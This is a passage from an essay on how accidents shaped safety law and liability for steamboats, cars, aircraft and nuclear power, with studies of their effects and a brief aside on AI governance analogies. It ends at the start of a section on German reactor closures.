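The inspection service lasted decades longer than the guard and was still operating well into the twentieth century. It had defenders early on, as the theory of lock-in would predict. In its first annual report, in 1853, the board of supervising inspectors claimed that many owners and crew members who had opposed the law were now among its "strongest friends". Some owners of ferries, tugs and freight boats asked for inspections even though the 1852 law exempted their vessels. In 1874 a Senate committee cited both steamboat laws as proof that Congress could regulate railroads.

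By 1842 American underwriters had stopped covering steamboats against boiler explosions, but in 1853 the supervising inspectors reported that insurance companies were much more willing to cover boats that had passed inspection.

The inspectors also received requests to examine locomotives and factory engines on land, which the law did not cover. In Britain, private companies did this work and also sold boiler insurance. Marten, chief engineer of one such company, the Midland Steam Boiler Inspection and Assurance Company, presented a paper on preventing explosions through inspection to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in 1866. His company had a financial reason to be strict because it had to pay when a boiler it insured blew up, whereas an American inspector under the 1838 law received his five-dollar fee whether or not the boiler later exploded.

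## The first deaths from cars and aircraft, and the rules that followed

Parliament first regulated steam engines on British roads in 1861, nine years after Congress created its steamboat inspectors. Most did farm work. Contractors drove them between farms to pull plows across fields on cables, and the largest weighed fourteen tons. The Locomotives Act of 1865, usually called the Red Flag Act, tightened the rules, and people still cite it as the classic case of a legislature holding back a new technology out of fear. In the United States, little more than court rulings and insurance governed cars for their first half century, while aircraft came under federal safety rules almost as soon as commercial flying began.

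### The Red Flag Act

The 1861 law allowed engines to travel at up to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. It also let the Home Secretary restrict them in any district where local people complained of danger or inconvenience. In *Steam Engines on UK Roads* (2020), Agnew writes that these "banning orders" increasingly hampered farm work from 1862 onward. Where an order applied, a plowing engine could not travel by road from one field to the next in daytime. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Home Secretary Sir George Grey told the Commons that he had generally confined engines to the hours between ten or eleven at night and six or seven in the morning.

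Engine owners and farmers campaigned against the orders, which led to the 1865 bill. It abolished the Home Secretary's power and replaced it with stricter fixed rules. These limited engines to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk in front. Hansard's *Second Reading* records that Lord Hardwicke, who presented the bill to the Lords, said the orders had almost ended the use of a valuable machine. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, expected to give the engines up if he could move them only at night. The bill's critics thought it too lax, and Lord Carnarvon called it "an absolute diminution of safety."

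The people who wanted to use the engines asked for the law and accepted a walking pace in exchange for being allowed to travel by day, so the usual story gets the politics partly backward.

Accidents had some part in this, but nobody in either debate gave a count. Grey said only that fatal accidents had occurred. Another member, Wykeham Martin, had a certificate from the authorities in Rochester and Chatham that engines had used their narrow streets for seven years without one. Most of the discussion was about frightened horses. After one member said that a man 100 yards off might as well be in the next parish, the Commons voted 90 to 32 to change the attendant's distance ahead of the engine from "not less than" sixty yards to "not more than." The final Act went back to "not less than." The flag seems to have been a late addition, since Carnarvon described an attendant who would signal with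 his hand.

One member argued that the public's real protection was the owner's liability for accidents. Grey did not go that far, but he added a clause preserving injured people's right to sue.

The debates offer little support for the popular explanation that railways and horse-coach owners wanted the law to kill a competitor. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* gives the protection of railways from steam coaches as the original purpose of the Acts, but no speaker argued for the railways, and steam coaches had mostly disappeared a generation earlier. The debates can't rule out private lobbying. Protectionism fits the 1830s better. Agnew cites the conviction of a London omnibus driver in 1833 for "wantonly damaging" a rival steam carriage, and suggests that one turnpike trust may have acted against steam carriages for fear of losing tolls from horse traffic. By 1865 the horse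 interest consisted largely of people who rode or drove horses and didn't want them to bolt.

The bargain gave the owners less than they had hoped. Agnew found that within months Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke had new local orders, one of which allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament called the flag a useless precaution in 1877 and said a committee had heard evidence that it frightened horses. Parliament dropped the flag the next year and let the attendant walk 20 yards ahead.

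The rest of the law lasted until 1896 because of how it defined a locomotive. The rules covered any road vehicle "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so when light gasoline cars arrived from Germany and France, they fell under rules written for machines many times their weight. In January 1896 a Kent magistrate fined Walter Arnold for driving a Benz at 8 miles an hour through a village where the limit was 2.

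Historians disagree about how much the law held back British motoring. Some write that it stifled the industry until 1896. Others give more weight to Britain's cheap coal and efficient steam engines, which reduced the need for gasoline engines, and to a smaller market than America's. But the size of the market doesn't explain why France did so much better. The timing suggests that the law mattered, at least for a few years. The promoter Harry Lawson registered his British Motor Syndicate in November 1895, when the law was already expected to be relaxed, and its Daimler company followed two months later. The law can hardly have held back British gasoline cars before the mid-1880s, because no country had them yet.

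### The death of Bridget Driscoll

On August 17, 1896, a car giving demonstration rides in the grounds of the Crystal Palace in London fatally struck Bridget Driscoll, a visitor in her forties. She was the first pedestrian killed by a gasoline car in Britain. The inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death, and the coroner said he hoped such a thing would never happen again.

Her death came too late to affect the Locomotives on Highways Act, which had received royal assent three days earlier. The Act relaxed the law by exempting vehicles under three tons from the old rules, including the need for a walking attendant, and allowing them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour. As printed in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, it required little safety equipment beyond a lamp at night and a bell.

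Driscoll's death did not bring the restrictions back. The Act took effect in November as planned. Montgomery explains in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths* that the Local Government Board, which could set a lower limit, chose 12 miles an hour, while its Irish counterpart, headed by a keen motorist, kept 14. It is unclear whether Driscoll's death influenced the English figure. In 1903 Parliament raised the limit to 20. The government had just committed itself to the new industry when Driscoll died, and a single death that a jury had called an accident gave opponents of the car a weak case. The Irish naturalist Mary Ward had died under an experimental steam carriage in 1869, also with no obvious effect on the law.

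### American cars from the courtroom to the 1966 law

After the first American car deaths, states and cities set speed limits and began to license drivers, but the federal government passed no safety law. Injured people went to court, where an old rule protected manufacturers. A person injured by a badly made product could generally sue only whoever had sold it to them. Because car buyers had a contract only with the dealer, they generally could not sue the manufacturer.

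Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, although a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), New York's highest court ruled that he could sue Buick directly, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Some earlier decisions had allowed such suits over inherently dangerous goods, such as mislabeled poison. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that any product belongs in that class if it is reasonably certain to endanger life when made carelessly. If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without new tests, it has a duty to make it carefully, whether or not it sells through a dealer.

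Other states gradually followed. Victims still had to show negligence, meaning that the maker had failed to take reasonable care. Courts began to drop that requirement for defective products only in the 1960s.

Most crashes involved a careless driver rather than a defective car, and many drivers had no money to pay a judgment, a problem that had also undermined lawsuits against steamboat owners. Massachusetts passed the first compulsory car insurance law in 1925, effective in 1927. No other state followed until New York in 1956. Compulsory insurance gets victims paid, but it may do little to prevent injuries. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and concluded that wider insurance had raised deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

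In 1966 Congress finally regulated the car itself, after a scandal rather than an accident. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, had attacked the design of American cars in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in late 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and in March 1966 its president apologized to a Senate subcommittee. That summer Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a dissenting vote. The act let a federal agency set minimum performance standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. Doctors and engineers had argued for years that padded dashboards, belts and collapsible steering columns would save people in crashes, so the content of the first standards was ready.

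The national death rates at each stage are roughly these:

| Year | Stage | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 | *MacPherson* | No reliable mileage figures |
| 1921 | Start of the national series | 24 |
| 1927 | Massachusetts requires insurance | 16 |
| 1966 | Federal safety law | 5.5 |
| 1980 | Fourteen years after the law | 3.3 |
| 2014 | Forty-eight years after the law | 1.1 |

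The death rate fell by an average of 3.2 percent a year from 1921 to 1966, and by 3.3 percent a year from 1966 to 2014. The 1966 law may still have made a difference, because the earlier decline had stopped before Congress acted, and the rate had risen slowly from about 5 at the start of the 1960s. The cheapest improvements, such as paved roads and traffic signals, may already have been in place in much of the country. If so, the law helped sustain a decline that would otherwise have slowed.

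In the first prominent study of the law, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars drove more dangerously, which offset the benefit almost completely. His time-series data implied that the standards had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths. Later research has mostly found that drivers offset only part of the gain. Charles Kahane, of the federal road safety agency, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. His estimate includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily, so it overstates the law's effect. Federal standards required manufacturers to install seat belts in new cars from 1968, but most people did not wear them until states began to require it, starting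 with New York in 1984.

### American aviation law from 1926 to 1958

Aircraft manufacturers and early airlines wanted federal regulation because insurers and investors were wary of a business in which anyone could fly anything. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Commerce Department began to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and run navigation beacons. The Act also required it to investigate accidents and publish their causes. An accident played a small part in the Act's passage. After the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm in September 1925, the Army officer Billy Mitchell publicly accused his superiors of criminal negligence, and President Coolidge appointed a board to review aviation policy. The board's recommendations helped the bill pass, though Congress had been considering civil aviation bills for years.

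The Commerce Department had a conflict of interest because it ran the radio beacons and also determined why airplanes crashed. On May 6, 1935, a TWA airliner low on fuel crashed in bad weather in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's investigators faulted the airline and its crew, while TWA blamed a faulty government radio beacon. A Senate inquiry led by Royal Copeland largely sided with the airline and strongly criticized the department for neglecting its navigation aids.

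Reform took three years and came only after more crashes, including a series in the winter of 1936–37. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a separate Air Safety Board whose only job was to investigate accidents. President Roosevelt abolished it two years later and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules. Independent investigation was therefore less secure than the usual account of steady progress suggests.

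The 1938 law also protected established airlines from competition. It gave the government control over fares and routes, as those airlines wanted, and over the next four decades the board admitted no new major airlines. Congress ended those controls in 1978 but kept the safety rules.

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside controlled airspace, so their crews were responsible for watching for other traffic. Investigators concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, but could not establish why. The remedy did not depend on the answer, because controllers with radar could keep aircraft apart even when pilots did not see each other. Plans to modernize the air traffic control system were already under way, and Congress paid for more radar and controllers. But it did not reorganize the agencies until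 after two collisions between airliners and military jets in April and May 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the second collision, and it became law in August as the Federal Aviation Act. The act created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with authority over both civil and military traffic.

This sequence fits DeLeo and colleagues' view that experience accumulates over several focusing events before a policy window opens. The number of lives each statute saved is much harder to determine. Airline deaths per passenger-mile have fallen more than a hundredfold since the 1930s, but the laws coincided with great changes in technology. For example, American jet airliners entered service two months after the 1958 Act.

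### How a no-blame investigation works

Accident investigation moved to the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967, and Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or write rules.

After an airline crash, the board's investigators take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. They invite the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the FAA to contribute technical staff, because these organizations know the aircraft best. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. Specialist groups establish the facts about subjects such as the engines, the weather and the crew's training, and the board publishes their reports. The board's staff then write the analysis without the outside parties, and its members vote on a probable cause and recommendations.

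Since the 1930s, federal law has barred the use of any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. People are more likely to admit a mistake to an investigator if the investigator's conclusion can't be used to sue their employer. The rule also lets the board name a cause on evidence that might not satisfy a court. Without the rule, a jury might treat an official finding as the verdict. Courts do admit the factual reports, however, and investigators can testify about what they observed. Victims' lawyers reasonably complain that the manufacturer's engineers are present when investigators take the engine apart, while the families' experts see it later. Britain's 2024 law on automated vehicles provides for inspectors who similarly investigate without assigning blame.

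Police and insurers usually investigate a car crash to find out who was at fault. Once they have found a careless driver, they have little reason to ask why the design of the road or the car made a small mistake fatal. Airline crashes get a different kind of inquiry partly because they are rare enough for a few dozen investigators to study each one in depth, which nobody could do for 50,000 road deaths a year.

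The board's findings become binding only if the FAA acts on them. The FAA must respond to each recommendation but can decline it. If it agrees, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders the owners of a particular model to inspect or repair it. It can also amend the federal regulations, which bind everyone they cover, but this takes longer because the agency must usually propose the change and hear objections first. Or it can issue an advisory circular, which only recommends a practice. In *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents*, Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues (2006) traced how accidents between 1988 and 2003 led to such actions. The FAA's database did not link rules to the crashes that prompted them, so they had to work through the board's recommendations and the FAA's replies.

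Researchers asked fourteen experts which of 137 aviation events had led to significant changes in policy, regulation or technology. Six replied and picked 26, which a further review cut to 14. Even in an industry famous for learning from accidents, only about one event in ten counted as a milestone, and the experts may have remembered the notorious ones best. An accident could be a milestone without killing many people. In 1988, part of the cabin roof tore off an old Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. One person died, and the accident led to years of work on aging aircraft. In more than half of the milestone cases, the accident reports listed the FAA's oversight as a safety issue, which is a good argument for keeping the investigator separate from the regulator.

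Critics call the FAA a "tombstone agency" that acts only after people die. Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, tested the nickname on six disasters between 1988 and 1999, each with at least 100 deaths. They combined inspections, penalties and new rules into one index, weighted by how useful aviation experts thought each activity was, and compared the year before each disaster with the year after:

| Disaster | Location | Change in FAA activity |
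|---|---|---|
| Pan Am 103, 1988 | Scotland | −11.5% |
| United 232, 1989 | United States | +29.6% |
| USAir 427, 1994 | United States | +4.9% |
| American 965, 1995 | Colombia | −9.9% |
| ValuJet 592, 1996 | United States | +267.6% |
| TWA 800, 1996 | United States | +45.2% |

The pattern by location is suggestive, since the FAA supervised all six airlines wherever they crashed. But there are only six cases, and the ValuJet and TWA disasters happened about two months apart. The mix of activities may be more informative. Surprise maintenance inspections, which the experts ranked among the most useful measures, increased the most. Fines also increased after accidents, but only those under $10,000, which the experts ranked as the least useful measure.

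### Limiting lawsuits over small aircraft

Small private aircraft had the same federal safety regulator as airliners, but from the 1970s their makers also faced many lawsuits. Airplanes last for decades, and a company could be sued over any aircraft it had ever built. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred most suits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. The Act immediately applied to about two thirds of the fleet.

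The law created an unusually good test of how liability affects the behavior of people who use a machine. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for taking less care when someone else will pay for the loss. This effect is usually hard to measure for products because a change in liability also changes how makers design them. Here the makers had designed the aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so the 1994 change in liability could not affect the designs.

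Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, begin with a simple model. An accident causes a loss *L*, of which the manufacturer pays a share *s*. Π is the chance of avoiding an accident. The owner takes more care, *e*, until another unit of it costs as much as it saves:

(1 − *s*) × Π*ₑ* × *L* = *g*′(*e*)

Here Π*ₑ* is how much one more unit of care raises the chance of avoiding an accident, and *g*′(*e*) is what that unit costs. The manufacturer's condition has the same form, with *s* in place of 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, the owner has no financial reason to be careful, and if it is 0, the manufacturer has none. Any value in between gives both too little reason to be careful. The 1994 law cut *s* to zero for old aircraft while the manufacturer's care stayed fixed, so the model predicts fewer accidents.

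To test this, the researchers sampled 20,000 aircraft and followed them from 1982 to 2003, which gave 367,176 aircraft-years. Because accidents are rare, they drew half the sample from aircraft that had had one and weighted the results to match the whole fleet. They compared the change after 1994 in aircraft over 18 years old with the change in younger ones, controlling for model, year built, uses and the general effect of age. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from a base of roughly 7 in 1,000. A second comparison, which used only the years after 1994 and looked at aircraft as they turned 18, gave a fall of 11.6 percent.

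Some of their checks support the result. The effect disappeared when they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, and when they searched for the year in which the pattern changed most, they found 1994. Other checks support it less. The estimate rises to 19 percent if they assume that accident risk changes linearly with age. The cleanest test, which compares only 17-year-old with 19-year-old aircraft, gives a fall of about 15 percent that is not statistically significant.

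Owners also seem to have changed how they flew. The share of old aircraft in active use fell by about 5 percent, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67 percent from a low base. To measure precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone, reasoning that these strike careful and careless pilots more or less at random. In that group, inspections within the past year, seat belt use and flight plans all became more common after the law.

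Part of the fall in accidents therefore came from less flying. The study measures accidents per aircraft per year rather than per hour flown, because the data on hours were poor. If owners drove instead of flying, some of the risk moved to the roads.

A bigger problem is that only minor accidents fell in the 2008 paper. They were just 12 percent of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to vanish to produce an 11 percent drop, which Helland and Tabarrok concede is too large to believe. They also estimate that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year, but this assumes that fatal crashes fell in proportion to the rest, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that major accidents did not fall. The journal version, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012), keeps the main conclusion. In a 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral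 Hazard*, Tabarrok puts the revised estimate at 13.6 percent and reports that major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure also declined.

The result applies to people who control the machine and risk their own lives in it. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have plenty of safety information, so less liability might not make users of other products more careful. Pilots' associations lobbied for the law, which limited their members' right to sue. A pedestrian hit by a car has no control over how it is driven. The study also cannot show whether manufacturers would build less safe aircraft if they faced no liability from the start, since the 1994 law left them liable for an aircraft's first 18 years.

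Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new aircraft too expensive for many buyers. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90 percent fall in sales to this. Owners kept flying old planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often. Recession and fuel prices probably account for some of the lost sales, so the share due to lawsuits is debatable.

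## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Congress shielded nuclear power from lawsuits before there was much of an industry, whereas it shielded the makers of small aircraft only after their industry had nearly collapsed. The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957, three months before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station started, and it still determines who pays if an American reactor harms the public. After the accidents that followed, the United States supervised its reactors much more strictly, while Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power and Japan shut down its reactors for years. Researchers can therefore compare stricter supervision with shutdown for a single technology.

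### Who pays for a reactor accident

In the 1950s, power companies would not build reactors they could not insure, and insurers had no accident record on which to base prices. A government study estimated in March 1957 that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act required owners to buy that cover, added $500 million of government money and capped liability at the total. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap helped encourage private investment.

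Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry. The owner of each plant site now buys $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor owner in the country owes up to $158 million per reactor, no matter whose reactor failed. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion. A possible 5 percent surcharge on the shared payments would bring it above $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

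If an accident did $1 billion of damage, private insurance would pay half and the industry would pay the rest, at about $5.3 million per reactor. An accident that did $100 billion of damage would leave more than $80 billion uncovered. Damage on that scale is plausible. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for Fukushima, excluding the cleanup, would reach 7.9 trillion yen, or roughly $70 billion.

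After a sufficiently serious accident, companies also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say victims are paid more reliably under it, and perhaps faster, than they would be through ordinary lawsuits. The supporters have a good case for an accident like Three Mile Island, which cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, but a much weaker one for an accident like Fukushima.

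The shared payments create an odd incentive. A company whose reactor fails pays no more into the pool, per reactor, than a company a thousand miles away. It has plenty of other reasons to be careful, since it would lose the reactor, but the pool also gives it a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. (Some researchers now look to nuclear liability law as a model for catastrophic AI accidents, as Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found.)

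### The accident at Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, and nothing on the control panel showed its true position. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply while coolant drained through the valve. About half the core melted before anyone realized. The steel vessel around it held, and little radioactivity escaped. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that no deaths or illnesses are attributable to the accident.

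An accident at an Army reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961 but affected public opinion far less than Three Mile Island did. By 1979 opposition to nuclear power was organized, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident. Company spokesmen gave reassurances that they had to retract. After officials misread a radiation measurement, the governor advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

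A similar failure had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the problem in time, and the reactor was at low power. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. A system like aviation's, with investigations and mandatory notices, might well have prevented the accident there.

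### Resident inspectors and INPO

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, published that October, found that the equipment was basically adequate but the people were badly prepared, including those at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The regulator then required companies to redesign control rooms, train operators on simulators, put an engineer with accident training on every shift and plan for evacuation within about ten miles of their plants.

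It also placed at least two resident inspectors at each site. These government employees live nearby and work full time at one plant. The regulator had authorized the program in 1977, so here too the accident expanded something that already existed.

The industry also reorganized itself, as *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes. Nine months after the accident, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant watching people work, then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The companies' joint insurer considers the grade when setting premiums. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, which by most accounts they dread.

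In a 1994 book on INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies that ran nuclear plants "hostages of each other." Another serious accident anywhere could have closed all of their plants, and the Price-Anderson Act would have required each company to help pay for the damage. This shared risk probably explains why they put up with outsiders criticizing their management. INPO keeps its reports confidential, so the public cannot check whether it is strict. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, publishes its findings and has no financial interest in the airlines.

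### Whether American reactors became safer

American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 they produced 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. That share rose to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. In *Learning by Accident?* (1996), the economists Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell also found a lower risk of unplanned outages after Three Mile Island.

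Much of the gain in output came too late to be a simple effect of the accident. Output relative to capacity was hardly higher in 1985 than in 1980, partly because companies kept shutting down reactors to refit them. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialized in running reactors bought almost half the fleet. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram attributed a 10 percent improvement in operating performance to those changes. Catherine Hausman found that safety did not decline at the plants that were sold, and that it improved on some measures.

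*Uranium Triangle* (2022) also disputes the starting date. From 1954 the industry had a very favorable political environment, in which one federal agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split that agency in 1974. The paper concludes that dismantling these arrangements made American plants safer, but it questions whether Three Mile Island was the main turning point. The chronology supports that doubt, since the split came five years before the accident and the resident inspector program was already under way.

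WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* summarizes a study by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette of 174 nuclear accidents worldwide between 1946 and 2014. The accident rate fell from the late 1970s and again after Chernobyl, but then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. The typical accident also cost less after Three Mile Island.

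The main risk comes from rare, enormous accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by Wheatley et al., extended the data to 216 events and measured each by its cost in dollars. In its model, the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), with α between about 0.5 and 0.6, so doubling *x* cuts the probability by only about a third. When α is below 1, the average cost never stabilizes as accidents accumulate, because the next one can cost more than all the earlier ones together. The paper estimates a 50 percent chance of another accident on the scale of Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, without allowing for improvements made since 2011. Wheatley told the University of Sussex that the industry's responses had helped but "did not sufficiently remove the possibility of extreme disasters."

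Cost is an imperfect measure of danger, since evacuating a wide area makes an accident more expensive whether or not it protects anyone. But the warning about rare events is sound. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the 1977 near miss, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors and INPO's reviewers had both missed the damage.

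### Orders had collapsed before the accident

Companies in the United States had begun canceling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended reactor construction in the country. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, examined the dates on which companies started, finished and canceled reactors, and found that about 40 percent of the cancellations came before 1979. Companies placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

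The main problem was that demand for electricity fell short of what power companies had expected. It grew about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, but only around 3 percent a year after the oil shocks. Power companies normally want 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand. They had 27 percent more in 1974, and between 30 and 41 percent more from 1975 to 1984. In the second half of 1974 they postponed about half of all nuclear projects and canceled nine reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Interest rates then peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, which made borrowing ruinously expensive for a plant that took ten years to build.

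Most cancellations still came after the accident. *40 Years After the Three Mile Island Nuclear Disaster* (2019), published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, counts 51 between 1980 and 1984. But the surplus capacity and high interest rates persisted, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the accident caused the cancellations.

The accident's effect is clearer for reactors that were already under construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* shows their costs and building times rising steeply. Koomey and Hultman found that reactors begun in 1974 took the longest to build, and suggest that these were just far enough along in 1979 to be expensive to change. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida still took only six years, so the new rules did not make construction impossible. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs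 without an accident of their own.

### Where the 72 percent figure comes from

A much stronger claim about Three Mile Island now circulates in debates over AI. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in global reactor construction and says that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

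The likely source is the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2011), in *Splitting Atoms*, who studied reactor construction in 123 countries between 1965 and 2000. He used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. In simplified form it is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (country's characteristics) + *c* × (period after the accident)

Here *p* is the chance that a country builds in a given year, and the characteristics include wealth and dependence on imported energy. If *c* is negative, *p* is lower after the accident than the characteristics alone would predict.

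If the 72 percent comes from this model, it is a fall in the probability that a country builds in a given year, which would take a 10 percent chance down to 2.8 percent. The number of reactors could have fallen by a different percentage, because a few countries, such as France, built a great many. A larger problem is that Three Mile Island happened in the same year for every country, so a variable that marks the years after it will also pick up the second oil shock, high interest rates and anything else that changed worldwide around 1979.

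Csereklyei reached a different result with data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She measured how much reactor capacity each country began building each year, and allowed for energy consumption, the previous year's construction and lasting differences between countries. Her estimates for the two accidents were:

| Accident | Without a time trend | With a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | −0.02 (*p* = 0.92) | −0.15 (*p* = 0.39) |
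| Chernobyl | −0.82 (*p* < 0.01) | −0.54 (*p* < 0.01) |

In the table, *p* is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the accident had no effect. Because she used logarithms, the Chernobyl estimates correspond to falls of roughly 56 and 42 percent. She found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island, although she thinks an accident can have a lasting effect in the country where it happens.

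She ran 30,504 regressions for each country to choose how long each accident's effect had lasted. Choosing the best fit makes an effect easier to find, so her result for Chernobyl is less secure than it looks, and her failure to find an effect for Three Mile Island is more convincing. But she also left out nearly all the plants that companies abandoned during construction after 1979, which removes many American projects from the years before Three Mile Island and makes the later decline look smaller.

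The two studies may be compatible. Fuhrmann found the largest effects in democracies and in countries that had not yet invested in nuclear power, and Csereklyei's data leave out most of the latter. Accidents may put off newcomers more than countries that already have reactors, trained staff and a suitable grid, which would be lock-in of the technology itself. Still, it would be a mistake to cite the 72 percent as the effect of one accident.

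### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the decision to leave

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had faults that Western reactors did not share. When its cooling water boiled away, the chain reaction sped up. The tips of its control rods could briefly raise the power as they went in, and it had no proper containment building. Csereklyei writes that Soviet engineers had known about the control rod fault since 1983, and that a similar accident near Leningrad in 1975 had apparently remained secret. About 30 people died within months. She cites a World Health Organization estimate of 2,200 eventual radiation deaths among some 200,000 cleanup workers.

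Engineers later modified the other reactors of this type, adding neutron absorbers and faster shutdown systems. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its plants.

A country's reaction had little to do with how much an accident had harmed it. Three Mile Island did not harm Sweden, but it led the country to hold a referendum in 1980 and decide to give up nuclear power by 2010. When fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden in 1986, the government did not speed up the closures. Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who explains the referendum mainly by the parties' short-term interests but thinks it would not have happened without the accident.

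On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima plant off from the grid, and a 14-meter wave overtopped its 5.7-meter tsunami defenses and flooded the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Japan then replaced its regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent one.

Japan shut down its reactors without passing a law to abandon nuclear power. Reactors stopped for routine inspections, and local and national politicians would not let them restart. By December 2011 only 10 of 54 were supplying the grid (Common Dreams, 2011), and by the following May none were. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and set a 2022 deadline for closing the rest. It already had a plan because an earlier government had agreed on a phase-out in 2000, though a later government had postponed the closures only months before the accident.

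### Deaths from closing reactors in Germany

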